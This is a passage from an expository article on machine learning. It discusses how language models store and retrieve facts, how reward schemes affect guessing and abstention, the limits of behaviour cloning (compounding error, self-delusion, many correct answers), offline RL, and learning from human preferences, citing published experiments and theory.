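In a later part of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much information a network can store. Because they had generated the facts at random, they could count the bits in them. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities carries 16 bits, and a whole biography, excluding the name, carries about 47. With enough training, networks of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a network with 100 million parameters could store about 4 million such biographies. *Incompressible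 Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate by Morris and others of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, where an exposure is one statement of the fact in any wording. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training tokens were uninformative junk, the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Even with 1,000 exposures, capacity amid junk was slightly lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. Putting a marker in front of the useful text, as a web domain might identify an encyclopaedia, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one.

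Learning a fact from text takes repetition, which narrows text's advantage over reward. A network might have to see a sentence hundreds of times to learn one name among 10,000. Guessing the name would still take far longer to succeed even once, and the model would then have to repeat that success too.

### Adding facts after pre-training

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that SFT on questions and answers adds new facts slowly and makes the model hallucinate more, even though it also trains on text. They first tested whether a base model, PaLM 2-S, could answer each question, using ten different prompts and sampling many answers. If no answer was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts.

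The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and learning them made it more likely to hallucinate, or give false answers, on other questions. In a linear fit, learning a dataset made up entirely of known facts raised test accuracy by 7.3 points, while learning one made up entirely of unknown facts lowered it by 8.3. After brief training on unknown facts alone, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning, but this fell to 55.8% once it had learned the whole dataset.

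Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the dataset also worked. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews later research that offers a partial explanation. After a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The lack of varied wording may also contribute, since a question-and-answer dataset usually states each fact in only one way.

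### Using reward to retrieve facts

Reward can help a model retrieve a fact it has already stored, though it may be a poor way to add a new one. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on closed-book questions. The models had to answer from memory, without writing out any reasoning, and earned reward only for a correct answer. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed every test question they found to share a fact with the training data.

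The results for Llama-3.1-8B, as percentages of correct answers, include a comparison with repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers:

| Question set | Before | SFT | Own correct answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 | 62.4 | 65.2 | 69.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 | 29.5 | 36.7 | 46.4 |
| PopQA | 23.5 | 29.5 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

RL training could hardly have supplied the facts, so the gains suggest better retrieval. The pass@k results also support this. On Natural Questions, one or two attempts after RL succeeded about as often as 16 to 32 attempts before it, but the gap between the models before and after RL narrowed greatly by 256 attempts. RL brought no improvement on SimpleQA, which has much harder questions.

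Reward can strengthen a model's recall of facts that it rarely produces, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that reward teaches little when successes are rare. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each training question before RL. Training only on the questions with no correct answer in those samples produced, on average, 83% of the gain from the full dataset, compared with 31% for an equally large set of questions that the model usually got right. The model could still recall some of the missing facts, since a fact that it recalls once in 1,000 attempts has an 88% chance of being absent from 128 samples. Repeated attempts during training found some of these facts, and reward then made the model recall them more often.

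Part of the measured gain may come from clearer answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged answers both in training and in the final test. In a check of 200 answers, it disagreed with human annotators only by marking correct answers wrong. The disagreement rate fell from 11% before RL to 5% after. If that small sample is representative, clearer answers could account for about 6 points of the average gain of about 10 points on the three easier sets.

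A similar problem appears in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, where Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA and let it reason before answering. Its exact-match score on TriviaQA rose by 27 points, but a measure that depends less on the form of the answer rose by only 10, from 60.1% to 70.0%. On the more lenient measure, accuracy also rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which the model hadn't trained on. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) also tested whether RL improves retrieval. After being rewarded on rare facts, the model could produce common facts of other kinds that it previously couldn't.

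### Stored but out of reach

Models could get much better at retrieving the facts they store. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model, given the original passage leading up to it, could supply it by completing the text or answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model could also, without the passage, answer four questions, including two that reversed the direction of the fact. For example, one question might ask where Oasis first performed, and a reversed one might ask which band first performed at the Boardwalk club.

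GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, among the strongest models in the test, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. The smaller Gemma3 models were missing many more facts, though the share they hadn't stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. All the facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in pre-training, so models may have stored a smaller share of the facts on other subjects.

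When the strongest models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. For facts they hadn't stored, the figure was at most about 20%. The benefit of reasoning seems odd at first, because recalling where a band first played requires no chain of deductions.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested why reasoning helps a model recall facts by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of hard questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the filler, so extra computation helps even when the added text carries no information. Real reasoning helped more, particularly when the researchers counted success over many attempts. For example, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly,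 but the right one after listing the kings in order. When the researchers extracted such related facts, removed any statement of the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off, they recovered much of the benefit.

Recall therefore depends partly on strategy, because a model that writes before answering has to choose which related facts to write. Reward could improve that choice, but Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in their trained model's reasoning, and the model often just reached the right answer sooner. Yang and colleagues obtained their gains without any written reasoning.

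### Learning to say "I don't know"

John Schulman, then at OpenAI, argued in a talk that reward has a further role, which Goldberg (2023) set out in more detail. Someone who writes a demonstration knows the correct answer but not whether the model has stored it. If the model has stored it, learning to copy the answer strengthens the link between the question and the stored fact. If it hasn't, the model may memorise that one answer, which does little good, or it may learn to give plausible answers in general, whether or not it has any basis for them. Training a model to copy another model's answers has the same defect, and may also teach it to decline questions it could have answered.

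In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers. Invented ones are usually wrong, so in the long run they should score badly, and training should favour answers based on stored facts or "I don't know". Goldberg adds that training can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it, so some supervised training may have to come first. He also warns that a model could learn to say it too often.

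The 2024 experiments on unknown facts support the argument's account of copying, but not Goldberg's stronger claim that supervised training can't avoid the problem, because early stopping and filtering both reduced it. Developers can also sample a model's answers to find out what it knows and then write suitable demonstrations. *TIAR* (2026) describes supervised methods that use "I don't know" as the target answer for questions the model can't answer. These methods still need information about the particular model that an ordinary demonstrator doesn't have. Goldberg counts any method that uses an external scoring function as RL, so scoring a model's answers to find out what it knows would be largely consistent with his argument.

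Whether reward teaches a model to abstain depends on how responses are scored. Suppose the model's best guess is correct with probability p. If a correct answer scores 1 and any other response scores 0, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better however small p is. If a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining still scores 0, guessing averages p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 0.5. If a wrong answer scores −3, the threshold rises to 0.75.

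Experiments in *TruthRL* (2025) support this. When wrong answers and abstentions received the same low score, training quickly reduced abstention almost to zero. A three-level reward that scored abstention between wrong and right answers preserved it. The right-or-wrong reward that improved recall for Yang and colleagues therefore also encourages guessing. Reward supports Schulman's conclusion only if an invented answer scores lower than an abstention.

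*KARL* (2026) reports that a three-level reward can also fail in the opposite direction, by making the model abstain too much. In a GRPO group with 60 wrong answers at −1 and 4 abstentions at 0, each abstention has an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong answer about −0.26, so the update pushes strongly towards abstaining. If correct answers are rare early in training, many groups look like this, and the model may come to abstain on everything. All attempts then earn the same score and learning stops, even on questions the model could have learned to answer. This danger seems manageable with careful tuning. In the experiments of *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

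### Facts from experiments and procedures from text

Some facts aren't in any text because nobody has discovered them yet. Suppose an agent repairing a company's software learns from a single error message that the payment server rejects any amount over 9,999. GRPO doesn't train the model to predict such messages, so it may only reinforce the habit of splitting large payments. The model could then act on the limit without being able to state it. To store the limit as a fact, developers could use next-token training on the agent's log, which is text that the agent had to act to produce.

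Reward can teach a fact more directly when very many attempts bear on the same question. For example, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played against itself and learned from the results which positions tend to win. Most facts in an encyclopaedia aren't like this, because getting one founder's name right doesn't help with the next.

Procedures pose the opposite difficulty for the division between knowledge and strategy, since models learn many of them from text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) searched 2.5 billion tokens of pre-training data and estimated which documents most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. For simple mathematical problems, a document that influenced one answer often had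 a similar influence on answers to other problems of the same type. The most influential documents often showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code, so the models seemed to have learned a general method from worked examples instead of retrieving each answer.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests the effect of procedures more directly, by training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary language, code or mathematics. This warm-up improved later pre-training in several domains. The abstract data contain no facts about the world, so the models most likely learned ways of handling information that they could reuse on ordinary text.

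## Where copying expert actions falls short

Even with plenty of demonstrations from a competent expert, a model that copies them can still go wrong in several ways. These failures bear on whether reward is necessary, because if models can learn procedures from worked examples, enough good demonstrations might teach them strategy too.

### How small errors compound

A cloned policy learns from situations the expert reached, but when it acts, it faces situations that result from its own earlier actions. A learner driver who has only watched someone hold the middle of the lane has never seen how to get back from the kerb. Ross and Bagnell formalized this concern as a bound, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from that bound.

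Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in a given situation. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at step t when the expert has chosen every earlier step, and let ε be the average of these chances. Now let the learner act alone. Until its first disagreement it stays in the expert's situations, so the chance that it first disagrees at step t is at most $\epsilon_t$. Nothing in its training limits the damage after that, so the derivation assumes the worst, a cost of 1 on each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all the steps gives

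$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of T counts the chances to go wrong, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil.

Take a learner with a 1% chance of error at each step. If the errors are independent, it completes a 100-step task flawlessly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. How much the other 63% of attempts suffer depends on the task. If the learner recovers at once from every slip, an average attempt contains one bad step. If the first slip ruins everything after it, an average attempt contains about 37. In that harsher case, a 10-step task has 0.53 bad steps on average and a 20-step task has 1.97, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the damage. (At 100 steps the bound itself is useless, since T²ε is 100 and no attempt could cost more.)

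Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that is closer to language modelling. A predictor errs 1% of the time when it is given the correct previous output, as in next-token training. When it is given its own previous output instead, it can make about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It begins with ordinary cloning. The learner then acts, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. DAgger adds these labels to the dataset, retrains the learner on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. With DAgger, the driving student gets near the kerb during training, and the instructor shows how to steer away.

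Ross and colleagues show that the extra penalty over T steps then grows as uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the largest penalty one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always undo a mistake at a penalty of 3, a learner with a 1% error rate incurs an extra penalty of at most 3 over 100 steps. If one mistake can ruin the whole attempt, u is as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. But it needs an expert available throughout training, which recorded demonstrations can't provide. On-policy distillation works in much the same way, with a teacher model as the expert.

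### When length stops mattering

The bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how the error rate itself depends on the length of the demonstrations. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the loss that language models already use. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that

$$\text{lost reward} \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

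Here R is the most reward an attempt can earn, n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Task length doesn't appear in the formula, so with a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ at 0.05, the learner loses at most 1.4% of the maximum reward whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. A neural network chooses among far more policies than that, so these figures only illustrate the formula.

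The proof works with whole attempts instead of single steps. The probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere during an attempt is the same whichever of them is acting, because both pass through the same situations until they first disagree. Moving from the expert's situations to the learner's therefore adds no error. The log loss summed over a demonstration measures the probability the learner assigns to the entire sequence, so enough demonstrations make any disagreement unlikely. A 1% chance of disagreeing somewhere in 100 steps amounts to an error rate of about 0.01% per step.

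This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which a learner with a 1% error rate per step completes only 37% of 100-step tasks without a slip. Longer demonstrations contain more examples to learn from, so when the same parameters choose every action, as in a language model, the error rate per step can fall as fast as the number of steps rises. Foster and colleagues also proved that, for such policies, questioning the expert during training can't in general improve on the guarantee.

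The guarantee assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. If even the best candidate errs at a fixed rate per step, the loss can again grow with length. Learning is also slower when the expert's actions vary, as human writers' do, since the same person may continue the same sentence differently on different days. The error then falls as one over the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. With a single pass/fail reward at the end, the error bound still doesn't depend on length. But if every step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length.

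Experiments partly support this. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the clone's loss didn't rise noticeably as the task grew longer. In the task most like text, where a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, the loss did rise with length. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the expert's policy, which has to be more complicated to close longer sequences. The same is probably true of many text tasks, since writing a long proof usually takes more than adding steps to a short one.

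Asking the expert can also help for reasons unrelated to length. In one constructed example, the expert's first move follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second move can repair any bad first move. A model that only copies demonstrations needs many of them to learn the first move, but one that can ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches itself can skip learning the first move and just learn the repair.

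In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that the case for learning to recover from mistakes applies to language models. A model can only add tokens to what it has written, so without some way to backtrack, it can't undo a mistake even if it detects one. In the terms of the DAgger guarantee, u may be nearly as large as T. They instead attribute RL's value to problems where checking an answer is simpler than producing one.

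This doubt matters less when the verifier scores only the final result. A bad line in a poem stays on the page, but when only the final answer to a mathematics problem counts, a model can write that its last step was wrong and start again. Some models began to do this during the RL runs at Thinking Machines. A coding agent can also undo an edit, so recovery is possible in much of the work developers now use RL for. But polished solutions seldom show recovery, because their writers have removed the false starts.

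### Copying someone who knows more

An imitator can match the expert's actions perfectly and still misunderstand them if the expert knew something that the record leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The record lists only which box the expert opened and what was inside.

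Half the records read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize". No record mentions a frog. A model trained on them learns to pick each box half the time, and to expect a prize whichever box comes first in the record. Both predictions are right when the expert is playing, since the expert's choice reveals where the prize is:

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{expert opens 1}) = \frac{1\times\tfrac12}{1\times\tfrac12 + 0\times\tfrac12} = 1$$

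Now let the model play without being told where the prize is. It samples "box 1", reads its own choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty. But it would have chosen box 1 half the time wherever the prize was, so the correct calculation is

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{model opens 1}) = \frac{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\times\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\times\tfrac12} = \tfrac12$$

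A million more records wouldn't help, because they would contain no frogs either. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. They solve it by treating the model's own actions as interventions, which are evidence about what happens afterwards but not about what was already true.

Repeated choices make the delusion worse. In another example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator starts with a belief of 0.2 in each machine, tries machine 3, and wins nothing. This should lower its belief in machine 3 to about 0.08. If it treats its choice as the expert's, its belief rises to 0.33:

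$$\frac{0.6\times0.25}{0.6\times0.25 + 4\times(0.1\times0.75)} = \frac{0.15}{0.45} \approx 0.33$$

Every failure doubles the odds of machine 3 against any other machine, and every win multiplies them by 18, so the imitator grows more confident whatever happens. In one of Ortega and colleagues' three simulated runs, it played machine 3 in the last 18 of 20 rounds, although machine 1 was the best. In another, it settled mainly on machine 2, and only the third run led it to machine 1. When the imitator treated its choices as interventions, it favoured machine 1 by the end of all three runs.

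Something similar can happen in text. For example, doctors might write in their notes, after examining a patient, that a rash isn't infectious. A model trained on these notes may write the same sentence when it has seen only the patient's complaint, and then advise a return to school as though someone had examined the patient. Schulman explains invented answers in the same way, because the person who wrote the demonstration knew a fact that the model may not have stored.

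Compounding error is a different problem from the delusion. DAgger was designed to teach a learner what to do in unfamiliar situations, and a learner that predicted the expert's choices exactly would have little need for that. The delusion remains however accurate the model is, as long as the expert's information stays hidden. Still, the fix that Ortega and colleagues propose resembles DAgger. During training, the model acts on its own choice, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done. The model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action. Recorded demonstrations can't support this training because they don't show what would have followed an action the expert never took.

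RL avoids the problem in the two-box game more simply. A model that learns from its own attempts finds a frog half the time, so it can learn that its guess is uncertain, even though it still won't know where the prize is. Copying the expert also works perfectly if the prompt tells the model where the prize is, and Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible wherever the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Language models often have such clues, so the size of the problem will vary greatly between tasks.

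### Many correct answers

A mathematics problem can have millions of acceptable solutions that differ in method or wording, but a user needs only one. Maximising likelihood means trying to reproduce how often the expert gives each answer, which is harder. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that maximising likelihood can fail even if every demonstration is correct.

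In the simplest case, each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. The learner is limited to two possible rules, that only 0 is ever correct or that both answers always are. The first rule is true, so every demonstration shows 0, which fits both rules. Maximum likelihood makes the learner repeat 0 on questions in the training set but imposes no preference on new ones, so a learner that adopts the second rule may answer 1 to every new question and be wrong each time. More demonstrations won't rule this out if there are so many questions that almost every test question is new.

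That failure depends on how the learner breaks ties, and a real network would probably keep answering 0. A second theorem does not rely on ties. Suppose a question has 200 possible answers, and the correct ones are answer 1 and answers 101 to 200. A rival rule counts answers 1 to 100 as correct. The expert always gives answer 1. The learner has to choose one rule and spread its probability evenly over the answers that rule allows.

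The true rule spreads probability evenly over 101 answers, so it gives the expert's answer a probability of 1/101, while the rival allows only 100 answers and gives it 1/100. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the rival, and the learner is right only 1% of the time, however many demonstrations it sees. A learner that could answer 1 every time would always be right. Maximum likelihood fails here because the learner can't represent how this expert chooses among correct answers.

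Likelihood training works well under the opposite assumption, that the expert's way of answering is one of a manageable number of candidates. Joshi and colleagues show that the error then falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations, much as in the guarantee by Foster and colleagues. Likelihood training has difficulty when the standard of correctness is simple but the expert's choice among correct answers is not. For example, a short answer key can be enough to check whether a solution is right, even when its author's exact wording is almost impossible to predict.

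For such cases, Joshi and colleagues describe a learner that keeps a weight on every candidate rule for which answers are correct. It gives the answer accepted by the rules with the most total weight, then sees a demonstration. It discards every rule under which the demonstration would be wrong. It then doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rules out its own answer, even though it never finds out whether that answer was wrong. If the demonstrations are always correct, the number of mistakes is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, so a million rules allow at most 19 mistakes. In both examples above, the learner picks the answer that every candidate rule accepts, so it makes no mistakes.

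This learner succeeds without any reward, so the failure comes from likelihood training, not from the use of demonstrations. But it would have to keep a weight for every possible rule, which is infeasible if the rules are all the possible parameter settings of a large neural network. An answer key or a test suite is a much easier way to train a model to treat wording as unimportant.

### Doing better than the expert

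Copying seems unlikely to produce anything better than the expert. Offline RL is one way past that limit. It learns from a fixed record of past actions and their rewards, without making new attempts. It estimates the reward each action leads to and prefers the best, but treats actions that are rare in the record with caution. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared offline RL with copying on the same or equally large datasets. Sergey Levine, a co-author, holds that new solutions come from optimisation.

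With data from a perfect expert and no further assumptions about the task, offline RL provably can't do better than cloning. It has an advantage when only a few moments in the task are critical. For example, a robot crossing a wide room can take almost any path, but has to steer precisely through the doorway. Cloning trains the robot to match the expert's arbitrary path across the room, while with offline RL it can learn from rewards that many paths are good enough. Offline RL can also do better if the trained model has to start the task from different places than the expert did, or if the data contain mistakes.

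Mistakes in the training data can even help. The robot tasks below were simulated, and the expert was a scripted program. The noisy data came from a less reliable version of that program and included failed attempts. All the datasets for a task were the same size, and the figures are success rates in per cent.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
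| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

In the noisy attempts, the robot got into situations that the expert avoided, and the rewards indicated which actions led out of them. A policy cloned from the same data would learn to repeat the failures. Keeping only the successful attempts avoids this, but it discards the useful parts of the failed ones. Suppose a robot gets from the door to the table in one attempt and then drops the cup, and in another attempt it starts at the table and delivers the cup. Offline RL can combine the useful parts of both to learn the full delivery from the door, which no attempt demonstrated.

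Offline RL's advantage on expert data depended on careful tuning. Without it, offline RL beat cloning on only one of the three robot tasks, and by less than 3 points. Cloning also won some comparisons, such as on human demonstrations of opening a door with a robot hand, where it scored 86.3% and tuned offline RL scored 79.1%. All of this evidence comes from games and simulated robots, so it is better evidence of what rewards can add to recorded actions than of how much they help language models.

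An imitator can also outplay its sources without being trained on rewards. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict moves in chess transcripts and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the dataset. They proved that sampling at low temperature, which picks the most probable moves more often, can produce this effect.

Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 70% of the time and plays each of three inferior moves 10% of the time. A faithful imitator does the same. Lowering its sampling temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales them to sum to one, so the best move's share rises to 0.49 out of 0.52, or 94%. At a temperature of 0.25 it rises to 99.9%. The players' scattered errors largely disappear, much as the wrong capitals did when a model always took its most probable answer.

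But if 70% of the players fall into a trap, the imitator falls into it 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. Offline RL could choose the minority's move instead, if that move won more games in the records. So an imitator can surpass every individual expert when most experts are usually right, but it needs information about results when most are wrong. Neither method has direct evidence about a move that no player tried.

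### When copying is enough

Long addition is close to an ideal case for copying when a correct program writes the demonstrations. The prompt contains everything the program uses, and the program always writes the same steps for the same sum. A large enough network can represent the program's rule, at least for sums no longer than those in the demonstrations. Enough demonstrations should then make errors rare even over many steps, and reinforcement learning would add little.

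Repairing a company's payment system is much less suited to copying expert actions. The engineer who wrote the demonstration may have remembered last month's outage, which the prompt doesn't mention. Many different repairs would pass the tests, and the finished patch doesn't show how the engineer recovered from two failed attempts. Developers could partly fix this by putting the outage report in the prompt, keeping the failed attempts and their corrections in the data, and collecting repairs from several engineers who make different mistakes. These changes wouldn't help with a fault that no engineer knows how to repair.

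## Why the best behaviour is hard to demonstrate

Often nobody knows what the best action is. Even when someone knows a good solution, they may publish only the result and not the search that led to it. Their way of working may also suit a person better than a model, and writing out a full solution usually takes more work than judging one. Experiments provide evidence about all four obstacles, although a single experiment often involves several.

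### When nobody can perform the task

The best action in a situation is the one with the highest expected reward, assuming every later choice is also the best one. To be certain of demonstrating it, a person would have to know how every alternative turns out. For example, nobody knows the best first move in chess, though anyone who has learned the rules can recognise checkmate.

Sometimes people can picture the behaviour they want but can't perform it with the learner's body. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots for this kind of task in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). One robot, Hopper, is little more than a jointed leg, so a person can't easily show it how to do a backflip. The researchers also saw no clear way to write a reward function for a backflip.

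Instead, someone watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. A second network learned to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip. If the rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

This gives 73% when the totals differ by 1 and 95% when they differ by 3. RL trained the robot to earn as much predicted reward as possible, and its new attempts supplied new clips to compare. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so the human feedback came to no more than 900 bits, or about 110 characters of plain text.

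The researchers gave the feedback for the backflip themselves. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm judged most of the other tasks, with mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, they favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent did better than one trained on the real score with the same kind of RL algorithm. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because the short clips were hard to judge.

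Judging also had to continue throughout training. When all the comparisons were collected at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies became very long.

### What finished work leaves out

A mathematician usually writes up a proof after finding it. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of showing that a triangle is equilateral. A model might find that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then conclude that the triangle is equilateral. People often state the conclusion first and the supporting steps afterwards, which hides how they got there.

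To try to put the search back, Du and colleagues asked volunteers who had once competed in mathematics contests to solve 50 hard problems and record their thinking in detail. In a second version, the volunteers marked the stages of each solution, including mistakes and changes of approach. A third version added simple special cases, and a fourth put the steps in the order in which someone might discover them. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, on each version and tested each resulting model on 256 competition problems.

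They did the same with solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that writes long solutions in which it tries ideas and checks them. The last column of the results is based on the most common answer from 64 attempts.

| Training solutions | Number | One attempt correct (%) | Majority answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, first version | 50 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
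| Human, fourth version | 50 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Human, fourth version, edited by the chat model | 50 | 7.8–10.0 | 15.6–18.0 |
| Chat model | 2,499–4,953 | 11.5–12.3 | 14.5–14.8 |
| Reasoning model, correct answers | 50 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| Reasoning model, wrong answers | 50 | 21.2 | 33.6 |

The human solutions barely helped. The base model, without any fine-tuning, scored 5.4% when its prompt contained 20 of the reasoning model's solutions. Putting the steps of the human solutions in order of discovery made no clear difference, so the missing search can't be the whole explanation. The outward signs of search don't seem to matter much either. Deleting phrases such as "but wait" from the reasoning model's solutions left the score at 18.7%, and having the chat model work a failed attempt into its own correct solutions gave only 11.1%.

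Some text does record people searching for a solution. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 study of long worked solutions, reports that base models can already branch between approaches and check for errors, and looks for the origins of both behaviours in pre-training data. Pre-training therefore seems to supply some examples of search, even if finished proofs contain few.

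Text can also omit things because its writer had other readers in mind. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that judges preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary that models usually learn to copy. The opening sentences were longer, but a small preference for them remained after the researchers adjusted for length. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the judges had strongly preferred the opening. In 13 the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it added information that wasn't in the article. The references were originally highlights on news websites, often for readers who had already seen the headline. A model that learned to copy them would learn to leave out key points and make up details.

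### Good steps for a person, poor steps for a model

The chat model that Du and colleagues used is a close relative of the base model they trained, so its solutions were probably in a familiar style, but they contained little real search. The human solutions contained search but varied in style between volunteers. Only the reasoning model's solutions had both a consistent style and real search, and they did much better than the rest. This fits the idea that a good example has to suit the model being trained as well as the problem.

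One possible reason is that a network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. A mathematician might see at a glance that an expression factorises and write the result on the next line, but a model may need several lines of working to get there reliably. A model can also try fifty small cases where a person would find that tedious and look for a shortcut. An expert's solution may therefore skip steps that the model needs and avoid methods that would suit it.

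The wording of solutions also matters. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on model-written solutions, even ones with wrong final answers, could improve reasoning more than fine-tuning on correct human solutions. Paraphrasing the human solutions to resemble the model's own writing also helped. If the paraphrases kept the same reasoning, part of the problem with the originals was their wording. The editing experiment by Du and colleagues also suggests that wording matters. Editing roughly doubled the score at best, but the edited solutions still did far worse than the reasoning model's.

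Fifty solutions by several volunteers are a small sample, and Du and colleagues remain optimistic that carefully edited human solutions could work. Surprisingly, training on solutions with wrong answers worked as well as training on correct ones. The model can hardly have learned much new mathematics from so few examples. It more likely learned to work at length and check itself, which a solution can demonstrate even if its final answer is wrong.

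### Writing costs more than judging

Comparing two summaries is less work than writing a good one, and people can often judge work that they couldn't have produced. Stiennon and colleagues relied on this to train models to summarise Reddit posts. They started with SFT on summaries written by the posters themselves. Paid judges then made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the judges' choices, then used RL to train the summariser to score well on the reward model.

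The judges preferred the summaries of an RL-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human references 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times as large, trained with SFT but not RL, 43% of the time. For the larger RL-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, the rate was still about 65% after an adjustment for length. The judges gave full marks to 45% of that model's summaries and 23% of the references.

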